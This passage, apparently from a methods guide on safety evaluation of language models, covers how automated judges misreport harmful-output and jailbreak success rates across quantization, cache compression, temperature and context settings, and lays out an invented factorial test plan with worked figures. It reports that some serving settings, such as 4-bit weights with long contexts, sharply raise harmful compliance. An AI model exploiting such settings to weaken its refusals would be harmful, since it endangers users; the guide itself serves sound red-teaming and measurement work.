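A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that it labels harmful. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all other replies that it wrongly labels harmful. If a configuration's true harmful output rate is α, then, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the judge will on average report a rate of

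TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In this invented example, precision and temperature do not interact. The judge flags 90% of harmful replies in every configuration. It also wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies in three configurations and 12% in the fourth, where garbled text is more common.

| Configuration | True rate | False positive rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, low temperature | 5% | 2% | 6.4% |
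| 4-bit, low temperature | 8% | 2% | 9.0% |
| 16-bit, high temperature | 10% | 2% | 10.8% |
| 4-bit, high temperature | 13% | 12% | 22.1% |

The true interaction is 13 − 10 − 8 + 5 = 0 points, but the reported rates give 8.7 points. Testing more prompts would make this false result look more certain without correcting it.

A judge that misses harmful replies can hide a real interaction in the same way. Suppose the true rate in the fourth configuration is 23%, which makes the interaction 10 points. If the judge catches only 52% of the harmful replies there and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the measured rate is 13.5% and the interaction almost disappears.

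A judge distorts the interaction much less if its error rates are the same in every configuration. The reported interaction in percentage points is then the true one multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is 0.88 for the first three configurations. This shrinks a real interaction but cannot create one where none exists. In log-odds, however, the same errors can create an interaction.

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still have different false positive and false negative rates on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true harm rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens because it misses more harm in the first and raises more false alarms in the second.

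Automated judges can disagree about which model is easier to attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) compared eight of them on the same replies from Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. By one author's labels, attacks succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama-3. The HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful compliance, put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI's moderation tool put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. The classifier missed many of Llama-3's answers to misinformation requests. The moderation tool flagged 32 of Llama-3's apparent refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. A setting that made refusals repeat more of the request could therefore raise the tool's reported rate even if the model complied no more often.

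*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels and finds that the judges' accuracy depends on the combination of attack and model. On plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to 58% on Gemma-27B's. These figures understate its accuracy on ordinary replies, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which excludes most obvious refusals. The audit varied attacks and models but not inference settings.

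### Soft refusals under a compressed cache

The choice of judge can produce an apparent interaction between settings, as shown by a study of KV cache compression that discards some of the stored keys and values instead of rounding them. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026, not the Q-resafe team) sent 200 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-3B after up to 2,048 tokens of neutral filler. The model answered each request twice with greedy decoding, once with the full cache and once with about 30% of it. The smaller cache kept the first four tokens and the most recent part of the prompt.

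A keyword rule and the HarmBench classifier then labelled the same replies:

| Filler before the request | Keyword refusals, full cache | Keyword refusals, compressed cache | Change by keywords | Change by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0 points | +0.5 points |
| 512 tokens | 96.5% | 93.5% | −3.0 points | −1.0 point |
| 2,048 tokens | 98.0% | 80.5% | −17.5 points | +0.5 points |

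Compression and context length interact strongly when the keyword rule labels the responses, since the drop from compression is 17.5 points larger with the longest filler than with no filler. The interaction is exactly zero when the classifier labels them.

The classifier appears to be more accurate. Chen and colleagues had a person label 56 replies on which the two disagreed, and the person agreed with the classifier on 53. Most were soft refusals, which withhold help without a standard phrase such as an apology. A third judge, based on Llama-3.2-3B, also measured almost no change with the longest filler (95.0% to 95.5%). The tested model's accuracy on 100 mathematics and logic questions stayed at 50%.

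However, the classifier only checks whether a reply clearly carries out the harmful request, so evasive or incoherent text can pass as a refusal. This matters most for Llama-3.2-3B with 4-bit weights, whose keyword refusals fell from 96% to 39% while its classifier score stayed at 100%. That gap could include many replies that were neither refusals nor harmful answers. The human check also covered only disputed replies, so it would have missed mistakes that both judges made.

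The disagreement depends on the compression method and the prompts. It disappeared with SnapKV, a method that keeps the entries receiving the most attention. On 200 prompts from the official HarmBench set, the refusal rate fell by 4.5 points according to both judges, so compression can sometimes reduce refusals even when the classifier measures them.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the main test with 4-bit weights. By the keyword rule, the loss from compression was 11.5 points, compared with 17.5 points with 16-bit weights. By the classifier, compression caused a 2.5-point loss, compared with a 0.5-point gain with 16-bit weights. Using 4-bit weights therefore made compression less harmful by the keyword rule but more harmful by the classifier, though 200 prompts are too few to establish either result.

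### Batch size and false flips

Labelling mistakes have an especially large effect on results when few labels change, as Kadadekar (2026) found in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*. The paper combines four experiments on whether refusals change when an engine processes a request alongside others. The first tested three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters at temperature 0, with batches of up to 32 requests. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of comparisons, while labels on capability tests such as multiple-choice questions changed in 0.14%.

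Scoring mistakes may explain most of the apparent gap between the flip rates on safety and capability tests, which had looked like a particular weakness in safety training. When a reviewer read 63 candidate flips, only 17 were real changes in behaviour. The other 46 (73%) were scoring mistakes, for example where the model had refused both times in different words. Rewording affects a refusal detector far more than it affects the scoring of a multiple-choice answer. Kadadekar estimates a corrected rate of about 0.16%, close to the rate for capability tests. The correction is rough because it relies on a single reviewer, who read only candidate flips and so could not find any that the scorer had missed.

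The second experiment extended the comparison to 15 models and found that safety labels did not generally change more often than capability labels. The ratio of safety flips to capability flips was 0.94, and safety flip rates ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. Changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81.

Models whose text changed more often also had more safety flips, with a correlation of 0.909. Kadadekar suggests using text changes to identify fragile models. But this experiment used automatic phrase matching without the manual correction. Phrase matching has more chances to misclassify a refusal when a model rewords its refusals more often, so scoring errors may explain some of the correlation.

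The last experiment tested the cause. Floating-point sums depend slightly on the order of addition, and standard GPU kernels (the routines that do the arithmetic) can change that order with batch size. Batch-invariant kernels keep it fixed. Kadadekar reran 55 candidate flips on vLLM with both types:

| Kernel | Label changes | Text changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22 of 55 | 25 of 55 |
| Batch-invariant | 0 of 55 | 0 of 55 |

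This is strong evidence that the kernels caused the text changes in this setup. It doesn't show that all 22 label changes were real changes in safety, because keeping the text identical would also remove label changes caused by scorer error. Batch-invariant kernels are still useful in a factorial test because they remove one source of label changes unrelated to the settings under study.

### Garbled, truncated and reworded replies

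High temperature can produce text that judges were not built to handle. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge that labelled replies as harmful when they contained only a marker for an unknown word or the end of the text. The researchers who used it had to filter those replies out. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives its judge separate labels for gibberish and for gibberish with harmful content, so the judge can record harmful fragments in broken text without counting incoherence itself as harm.

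Sampling also changes how models word their refusals. When Howard and colleagues sampled Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 2.0 on prompts that it refused under greedy decoding, 43% of replies departed from the usual refusal opening within four tokens, and roughly a fifth of all replies matched no known refusal opening. Yet on the same benchmark, a panel of three judge models still classed 93% of replies as refusals. Labeling refusals by matching them to a list of known openings would therefore have considerably overstated the drop in refusals.

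False alarms also add up when the tester counts prompts with at least one harmful reply. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of ten safe replies on 9.6% of prompts. Ten sampled replies per prompt would therefore produce a higher harmful rate than one greedy reply, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the early decoding experiment by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues on Llama 2, with 49 replies per prompt at each setting, and the same counting rule changed the result. The success rate per reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature.

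A token limit can cut off a reply before its harmful part, as it did in Kaya's forced-start test. If a setting lengthens the preamble before a model complies, the judge will miss more harm in that configuration. For example, suppose 20% of replies would be harmful in each of two configurations, but the limit cuts off the harmful part in a quarter of those replies in one configuration and half in the other. The judge would then report rates of 15% and 10%. The tester should report how many replies reach the limit in each configuration, and let those replies finish before judging them.

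Punctuation can cause a phrase detector to miss matches. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 used curly apostrophes, which do not match a search for "can't" with a straight apostrophe. The problem affected 134 of o3's replies and none of GPT-4o's, so the scoring code converts all apostrophes to one form before searching.

Phrase detectors can also fail badly on quantized models. In Kadadekar's earlier quantization study, the refusal rates from phrase matching and the judge model differed by 65 points for Mistral-7B's Q4_K_M build. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 labels, and none of the builds flagged as hidden dangers changed category. This makes it less likely that the results came from quirks of the first judge, but the two judges could still share mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which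 judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

### Checking and correcting the labels

Judges should see the prompt and the reply but not the configuration. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a check in which human raters also could not see the automated judges' verdicts. The raters labelled 300 replies from the conditions behind the paper's main claims. The main automated judge agreed with them on 92 of 97 replies, and all five of its mistakes overstated the attacks' success. Some conditions had only 14 to 20 labelled replies, which is too few to tell a false positive rate of 2% from one of 12%. Hiding the configuration cannot prevent mistakes caused by the text itself, and garbled text may reveal that the temperature was high.

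Human labels therefore need to come from every configuration. A purely random sample wastes effort when harm is rare, so the tester can sample flagged and unflagged replies separately and weight the results:

true rate = (share flagged × share of those that are harmful) + (share not flagged × share of those that are harmful)

In the first example, the judge flags 22.1% of replies in the fourth configuration. People would find about 53% of the flagged replies harmful, along with 1.7% of the unflagged ones. The estimated harmful rate is 0.221 × 0.53 + 0.779 × 0.017, or about 13%, which matches the true rate.

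Labelling 100 flagged and 100 unflagged replies in each of the four configurations would add a standard error of about 2.2 points to the interaction, as much as the sampling error in the earlier example with 500 shared prompts. About two-thirds of the added variance comes from the unflagged replies, where a few missed cases can change the estimate a lot. A second judge can help find these missed cases. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, all eight judges agreed on 928 of 1,040 replies, and the other 112 contained 39 of the 48 harmful ones. The tester can label more of the disputed replies, but should also sample replies the judges agree on and weight each group by its size.

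A cheaper option is to estimate the judge's error rates once and correct every configuration with them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard formula from medical screening:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the fourth configuration's own error rates, the formula gives (0.221 − 0.12) / (0.90 − 0.12), or 13%. With the 2% false positive rate from the other three configurations, it gives 22.9%, and the false interaction grows from 8.7 points to 9.9. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the mix of replies changes, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same, which is the assumption most in doubt when the settings change.

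*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this in a comparison of two models' accuracy on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with error rates shared across both models widened the gap to 33 points. Correcting with separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's TPR − FPR for each system, with an interval, and the difference between systems. A value near zero means the judge is almost useless, and the tester should replace it instead of correcting its labels.

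Harmless control prompts are an easier way to spot a problem. If the judge flags more replies to plainly harmless requests in one configuration, either its false positive rate has risen or the model has started to add harmful content, and reading a few replies should show which. Labelled refusals of harmful requests are still needed, because a judge may handle them differently from replies to harmless requests, as OpenAI's moderation tool did with refusals about bombs.

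Running the baseline settings more than once shows how many labels change even when the settings stay the same. The tester can also send the same replies to the judge twice to separate changes in its decisions from changes in the model's text. It makes sense to keep the judge's version fixed and mix replies from all configurations in random order, so that any drift in the judge affects them equally. But repeating the baseline cannot reveal labeling mistakes that occur only under other settings, so the tester still needs human labels from each configuration.

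## What would a complete study look like on a fixed budget?

This study and its results are invented. An operator plans to serve an open-weight model for processing long documents, using 4-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache, temperature 0.7 and contexts of up to 16,000 tokens. The operator can pay for 60,000 labelled responses and will accept a harmful output rate of up to 10% on a deliberately difficult set of requests.

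| Stage | Configurations | Prompts | Replies per prompt | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Screen eight settings | 16 | 1,000 harmful | 1 | 16,000 |
| Extra combinations, alongside stage one | 8 | 125 harmful | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2. Full factorial on four settings | 16 | 1,000 harmful | 1 | 16,000 |
| 3. Map temperature and context length | 12 | 1,000 harmful | 1 | 12,000 |
| 4. Repeat key configurations | 3 | 1,000 new harmful | 4 | 12,000 |
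| 4. Check over-refusal | the same 3 | 500 harmless | 2 | 3,000 |
| Total | 55 runs | 2,500 different prompts | | 60,000 |

The first three stages share one set of harmful prompts, and the extra combinations use a sample of it. Dunn's *Source code for process_improve.experiments.strategy.budget* gives a rule of thumb for industrial experiments: 25% to 40% of the budget for screening, 40% to 55% for optimisation and 5% to 15% for confirmation. This plan allocates 28%, 47% and 25%. Confirmation gets more because the operator's safety claim will depend on it. The whole study needs less than a fifth as many responses as the 322,000 that Prasad and Pal collected, though they tested nine models.

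### Stage one: eight settings in 16 runs

NIST's *Fractional factorial design specifications and design resolution* lists a resolution IV design for eight factors in 16 runs. If A to H are the settings in the order below, one version sets E = BCD, F = ACD, G = ABC and H = ABD.

| Setting | − level | + level | Estimated main effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (A) | 16-bit | One named 4-bit build | +8.1 |
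| KV cache (B) | 16-bit | 8-bit | +1.4 |
| Temperature (C) | 0.7 | 1.0 | +2.8 |
| Top-p (D) | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.3 |
| Added text (E) | 4,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | +9.9 |
| System message (F) | Usual message | Usual message plus safety instructions | −0.5 |
| Chat template (G) | Developer's | Hugging Face's | +0.2 |
| Backend (H) | vLLM | SGLang | −0.4 |

Each effect has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The tester decided beforehand to keep every setting with an estimated effect of at least 1 point, so weights, cache, temperature and added text go on to stage two.

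The 16 runs also show an interaction of about 13.6 points, but four pairs of settings share its column of signs:

- weights and added text;
- cache and system message;
- top-p and chat template;
- temperature and backend.

The interaction is most likely between weights and added text, because they have the largest main effects. The 16 runs already contain every combination of the four remaining settings, so if the four dropped settings have no effect, the interaction must be between those two. Stage two holds the dropped settings fixed, so the tester doesn't have to rely on that assumption.

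A tester who suspected weights and context length from the start could spread the same 16,000 responses over 32 configurations, with 500 prompts in each. In the 32-run design that NIST describes, the 13 two-factor interactions involving either of two chosen factors are not aliased with any other two-factor interaction, but the tester would have to prepare twice as many configurations.

### Stage two: every combination of four settings

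These are the harmful output rates in the full factorial:

| Weights | KV cache | 4,000 tokens, T = 0.7 | 4,000 tokens, T = 1.0 | 64,000 tokens, T = 0.7 | 64,000 tokens, T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% | 3% | 4% | 7% |
| 4-bit | 16-bit | 3% | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| 4-bit | 8-bit | 3% | 6% | 19% | 24% |

To calculate the interaction between weights and context length, the tester averages the four rates for each combination of those two settings. For 4-bit weights and 64,000 tokens, the average is (17 + 22 + 19 + 24) / 4 = 20.5%.

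| | 4,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | Effect of longer context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2.5% | 5% | +2.5 points |
| 4-bit weights | 4% | 20.5% | +16.5 points |
| Effect of 4-bit weights | +1.5 points | +15.5 points | |

The interaction is 20.5 − 5 − 4 + 2.5 = 14 points, with a standard error of about 0.8 if the replies are independent. It also appears on the log-odds scale, where adding the separate effects predicts only 8% for the combination that reached 20.5%.

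Averaging the separate effects gives main effects of 8.5 points for weights, 9.5 for context length, 2.5 for temperature and 1 for cache. The other five interactions are 1 or 2 points each, and none is statistically significant after Holm's correction for testing six pairs.

A mixed-effects model can refine these estimates. In its AI 800-3 report, NIST tested this approach on benchmark results from 22 language models and found that it quantified uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression.

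### The same budget, one setting at a time

Testing the eight settings one at a time takes nine configurations, so each could have about 6,670 of the 60,000 responses. If these tests measured the same rates, they would show that 4-bit weights add 1 point, 64,000 tokens add 2, temperature 1.0 adds 1 and the 8-bit cache adds nothing.

| Configuration at temperature 0.7 | One-at-a-time prediction | Rate in stage two |
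|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights, 16-bit cache, 64,000 tokens | 5% | 17% |
| 4-bit weights, 8-bit cache, 64,000 tokens | 5% | 19% |

Adding the effects in log-odds raises the predictions to only 6%. An operator relying on these predictions would approve 64,000-token contexts with the planned build and cache. The model would then give about 190 harmful answers per thousand harmful requests, almost twice the limit.

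One-at-a-time testing measures effects at the baseline more precisely than stage two does. Its estimate of the 1-point effect of 4-bit weights has a standard error of about 0.3 points, compared with 0.7 for the same two configurations in stage two.

An adaptive version, which keeps each change that raises the harmful output rate, could also find the dangerous combination. Starting from a rate of 2%, it would keep 4-bit weights, which raise the rate to 3%, reject the 8-bit cache, which leaves it at 3%, and keep temperature 1.0, which raises it to 4%. With 64,000 tokens, the rate would then reach 22%. This takes only five configurations, but noise could hide either of the 1-point rises.

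### Stage three: where does the rate pass the limit?

The map covers the 4-bit build with the 8-bit cache, the worst pair of precisions in stage two. Stage two already measured its four corners. The tester could complete a three-by-three grid with five more runs, but NIST warns that a face-centred design cannot be orthogonally blocked. A shift in the results between the two stages could therefore look like curvature. The tester runs all nine configurations together in random order:

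| Temperature | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | Estimated length at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3% | 7% | 19% | 26,000 tokens |
| 0.85 | 4% | 9% | 21% | 19,000 tokens |
| 1.0 | 6% | 12% | 24% | 11,000 tokens |

The tester estimates the crossings in the last column by interpolating between neighbouring results in log-odds, then uses the remaining three runs to test them. All three give rates between 9% and 11%, so the rate seems to rise gradually near the limit.

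The planned configuration, at temperature 0.7 and 16,000 tokens, is inside the acceptable region. The map would not apply to another build of the model, even at the same temperature. *TempQuant* found that a 3-bit GPTQ build of Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.6 spread its probabilities as widely, on average, as the original model did at 0.74.

### Stage four: unseen prompts

The tester used results from the earlier stages to choose the settings, so the rates from those stages partly reflect tuning to their prompts. Sengupta describes a similar limit in the study of training methods, which used the same text for preliminary tuning and the final comparisons. Stage four therefore uses 1,000 new harmful prompts, and the tester does not look at their results until the configurations are final.

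| Configuration | Rate in earlier stages | Rate on new prompts (95% interval) | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 16-bit weights and cache, T = 0.7, 4,000 tokens | 2% | 2.3% (1.6 to 3.0) | 3% |
| Planned: 4-bit weights, 8-bit cache, T = 0.7, 16,000 tokens | 7% | 7.8% (6.5 to 9.1) | 4% |
| Worst: 4-bit weights, 8-bit cache, T = 1.0, 64,000 tokens | 24% | 21.5% (19.5 to 23.5) | 4% |

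The intervals assume that about half of the variation comes from differences between prompts. The worst configuration's rate fell slightly on the retest, as the highest of many noisy results often does.

People then label 200 flagged and 500 unflagged replies from the planned configuration, and smaller samples from the other two. The budget already includes these replies. If 88% of the flagged replies and 1% of the unflagged ones are harmful, the corrected rate for the planned configuration is still about 7.8%. The interval becomes roughly 6.4% to 9.2%, so the configuration passes.

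Four replies per prompt give a good estimate of the average failure rate but can easily miss a rare failure on any one prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) argues that even hundreds of samples per input are probably too few to show a model's full tendency to misbehave.

### A failure that stage one hides

Suppose a different model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests in almost every configuration. The rate rises to 80% when 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache and 64,000 tokens are combined, unless the system message includes the safety instructions.

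Stage one would miss this. In its design, the sign for the system message is always the product of the signs for weights, cache and added text, so the safety instructions are on whenever those three settings are all at their + levels. This happens in two of the 16 runs, and in both the instructions prevent the failure. Every run therefore gives 2%, every estimated effect is zero, and the tester has no reason to keep any of the four settings.

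The eight extra combinations in the budget guard against this. Each changes seven settings and leaves a different one at its − level. Together with the baseline, which stage one already includes, they form a covering array for pairs. Qin and colleagues list tools that build smaller arrays, such as ACTS and PICT, but a smaller array might not include the dangerous combination. For any three settings and any fourth, the larger array has a combination that changes the three and leaves the fourth unchanged.

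In this example, the run without safety instructions would produce about 100 harmful answers from 125 prompts, while the other seven runs would produce two or three each. To find the cause, the tester could start from the failing run and change the seven other settings back one at a time. The rate of harmful answers would drop to 2% only when the tester changed back the weights, the cache or the added text. These seven extra runs would take 875 responses, which the tester could reallocate from stage two.

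The extra runs would still miss a failure that either of two settings can prevent at its + level, because every extra run has at least one of the two at that level. Arrays that cover combinations of more settings would catch more such failures. According to *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025), studies of software suggest that covering every combination of four to six settings sometimes comes close to exhaustive testing. With only 125 prompts per run, the extra combinations are also poor at detecting small increases.

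### When to stop or change the plan

The tester should write the stopping rules before collecting data:

- If the baseline's rate differs by more than 2 points between stages, pause and look for a change in the software, template or judge.
- If stage one finds no main effect of at least 1 point and no clear interaction, and no configuration exceeds 10%, skip stages two and three and use their responses for more unseen prompts.
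- If an extra combination exceeds 10%, find the settings responsible before choosing the factors for stage two.
- End stage three early if the whole interval for the 10% crossing at the planned temperature lies well above or below the planned context length.
- Complete stage four whatever the early results are. Approve the planned configuration only if the upper end of its corrected interval is below 10%.

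Within a stage, it makes sense to work in blocks of 250 prompts and run each block through every configuration before starting the next. If the study is interrupted, it will have fewer prompts, but the finished blocks will still cover every configuration. This approach would have been useful to Levy and colleagues, who completed only part of their planned design and report that rate limits on their model service made large parallel runs impractical.

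Checking for significance after every block raises the risk of a false alarm. With four checks at the 5% level, the risk is about 13%. Testers can avoid this problem by using e-values, which measure the evidence against there being no effect. With methods designed for repeated checks, the chance of an e-value ever reaching 20 is at most 5% if there is no effect. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) calculates e-values after each batch in a factorial experiment on prompt wording, using a DeepSeek model through its API. A tester could use this approach to end stage two early once the main interaction is clear, but estimates of the smaller interactions would then be less precise.

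### With only an API

An evaluator with only API access cannot choose the weights, cache, backend or template, and often cannot find out what they are. The evaluator may be able to vary only temperature, context length, system message and reasoning effort. With two values each, a full factorial of these four settings has 16 configurations, so the evaluator needs no screening stage.

| Step | Configurations | Prompts | Replies per prompt | Responses |
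|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that each setting has an effect | 5 | 100 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Full factorial | 16 | 1,000 | 1 | 16,000 |
| Map context length at two temperatures | 6 | 1,000 | 1 | 6,000 |
| Repeat the baseline on ten days | 1 | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Planned and worst configurations, new harmful prompts | 2 | 1,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
| Planned and worst configurations, harmless prompts | the same 2 | 500 | 2 | 2,000 |
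| Total | | | | 35,000 |

The first check matters because an API can accept a setting and ignore it. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that the model silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, so a factorial test of temperature would compare identical configurations. Without temperature, the full factorial has eight configurations, the map of context length has three, and the total falls to 24,000 responses.

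Sampling settings may also have little effect on average rates. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, each of eight models' jailbreak success rates varied by only 0.3 to 1.5 points across combinations of temperature and top-p. Results on individual prompts were less consistent than this suggests, with agreement between settings of 0.60 to 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If average rates hardly change, sampling more replies to each prompt may be more informative than testing more temperatures.

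The evaluator should set every available parameter explicitly. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) set temperature and reply length but left top-p and top-k at the provider's defaults. It also did not record the provider's model revision, quantization settings or hardware, so nobody can now reconstruct its configurations.

The evaluator's account can also affect whether a test runs. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe a check that rejects some requests in which code has edited earlier parts of a conversation. Claude Fable 5.1 applies this check by default only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, so a scripted conversation that works for one evaluator could be rejected for another.

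If several providers serve the same open-weight model, the evaluator can treat the provider as a factor. A difference between providers would show that how the model is served affects the results, but not whether precision, template, backend or a content filter caused the difference. Results from an API therefore describe a service during the test period. Repeating the baseline during that period can reveal some changes to the service.

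### What the report must state

Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026) has a useful minimum list for a single configuration: the GPU and driver, the exact quantized model, the backend and its version, the source of the chat template, the versions of the safety classifiers, and the sampling parameters. A factorial study needs more:

- **Settings:** every level tested, the fixed value of every other known setting, and any setting the evaluator could not see.
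- **Text sent to the model:** the full system message and template, including anything the software adds. In the study of repeated evaluation, the client appended a directive to Qwen's system messages even when there was no safety prompt.
- **Configurations:** all those planned, run, failed or excluded, with the settings the engine actually applied.
- **Prompts and replies:** sources, subjects and languages, the number of prompts and replies, the token limit, and which prompts were unseen.
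- **Labels:** the judge's version and instructions, and its error rates in each configuration where people checked it.
- **Results:** the rate and interval for every configuration, the scale used for interactions, and the effects that the design cannot separate.
- **Procedure:** dates, run order, stopping rules and departures from the plan.

The report should also explain what each level did in practice. Banterhearts found that sending up to eight requests at once had no effect on safety, but Ollama queued the requests and processed them one at a time, so the result does not apply to an engine that processes them in a batch.

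The invented study would support a claim limited to the conditions it tested: "The model gave harmful answers to an estimated 7.8% of single-turn requests like those tested (95% interval 6.4% to 9.2%) when run with this 4-bit build, 8-bit cache, backend, template and system message, at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, with 16,000 tokens of unrelated text." The operator would need further tests before applying this estimate to other builds, related documents, longer conversations or jailbreak attacks.
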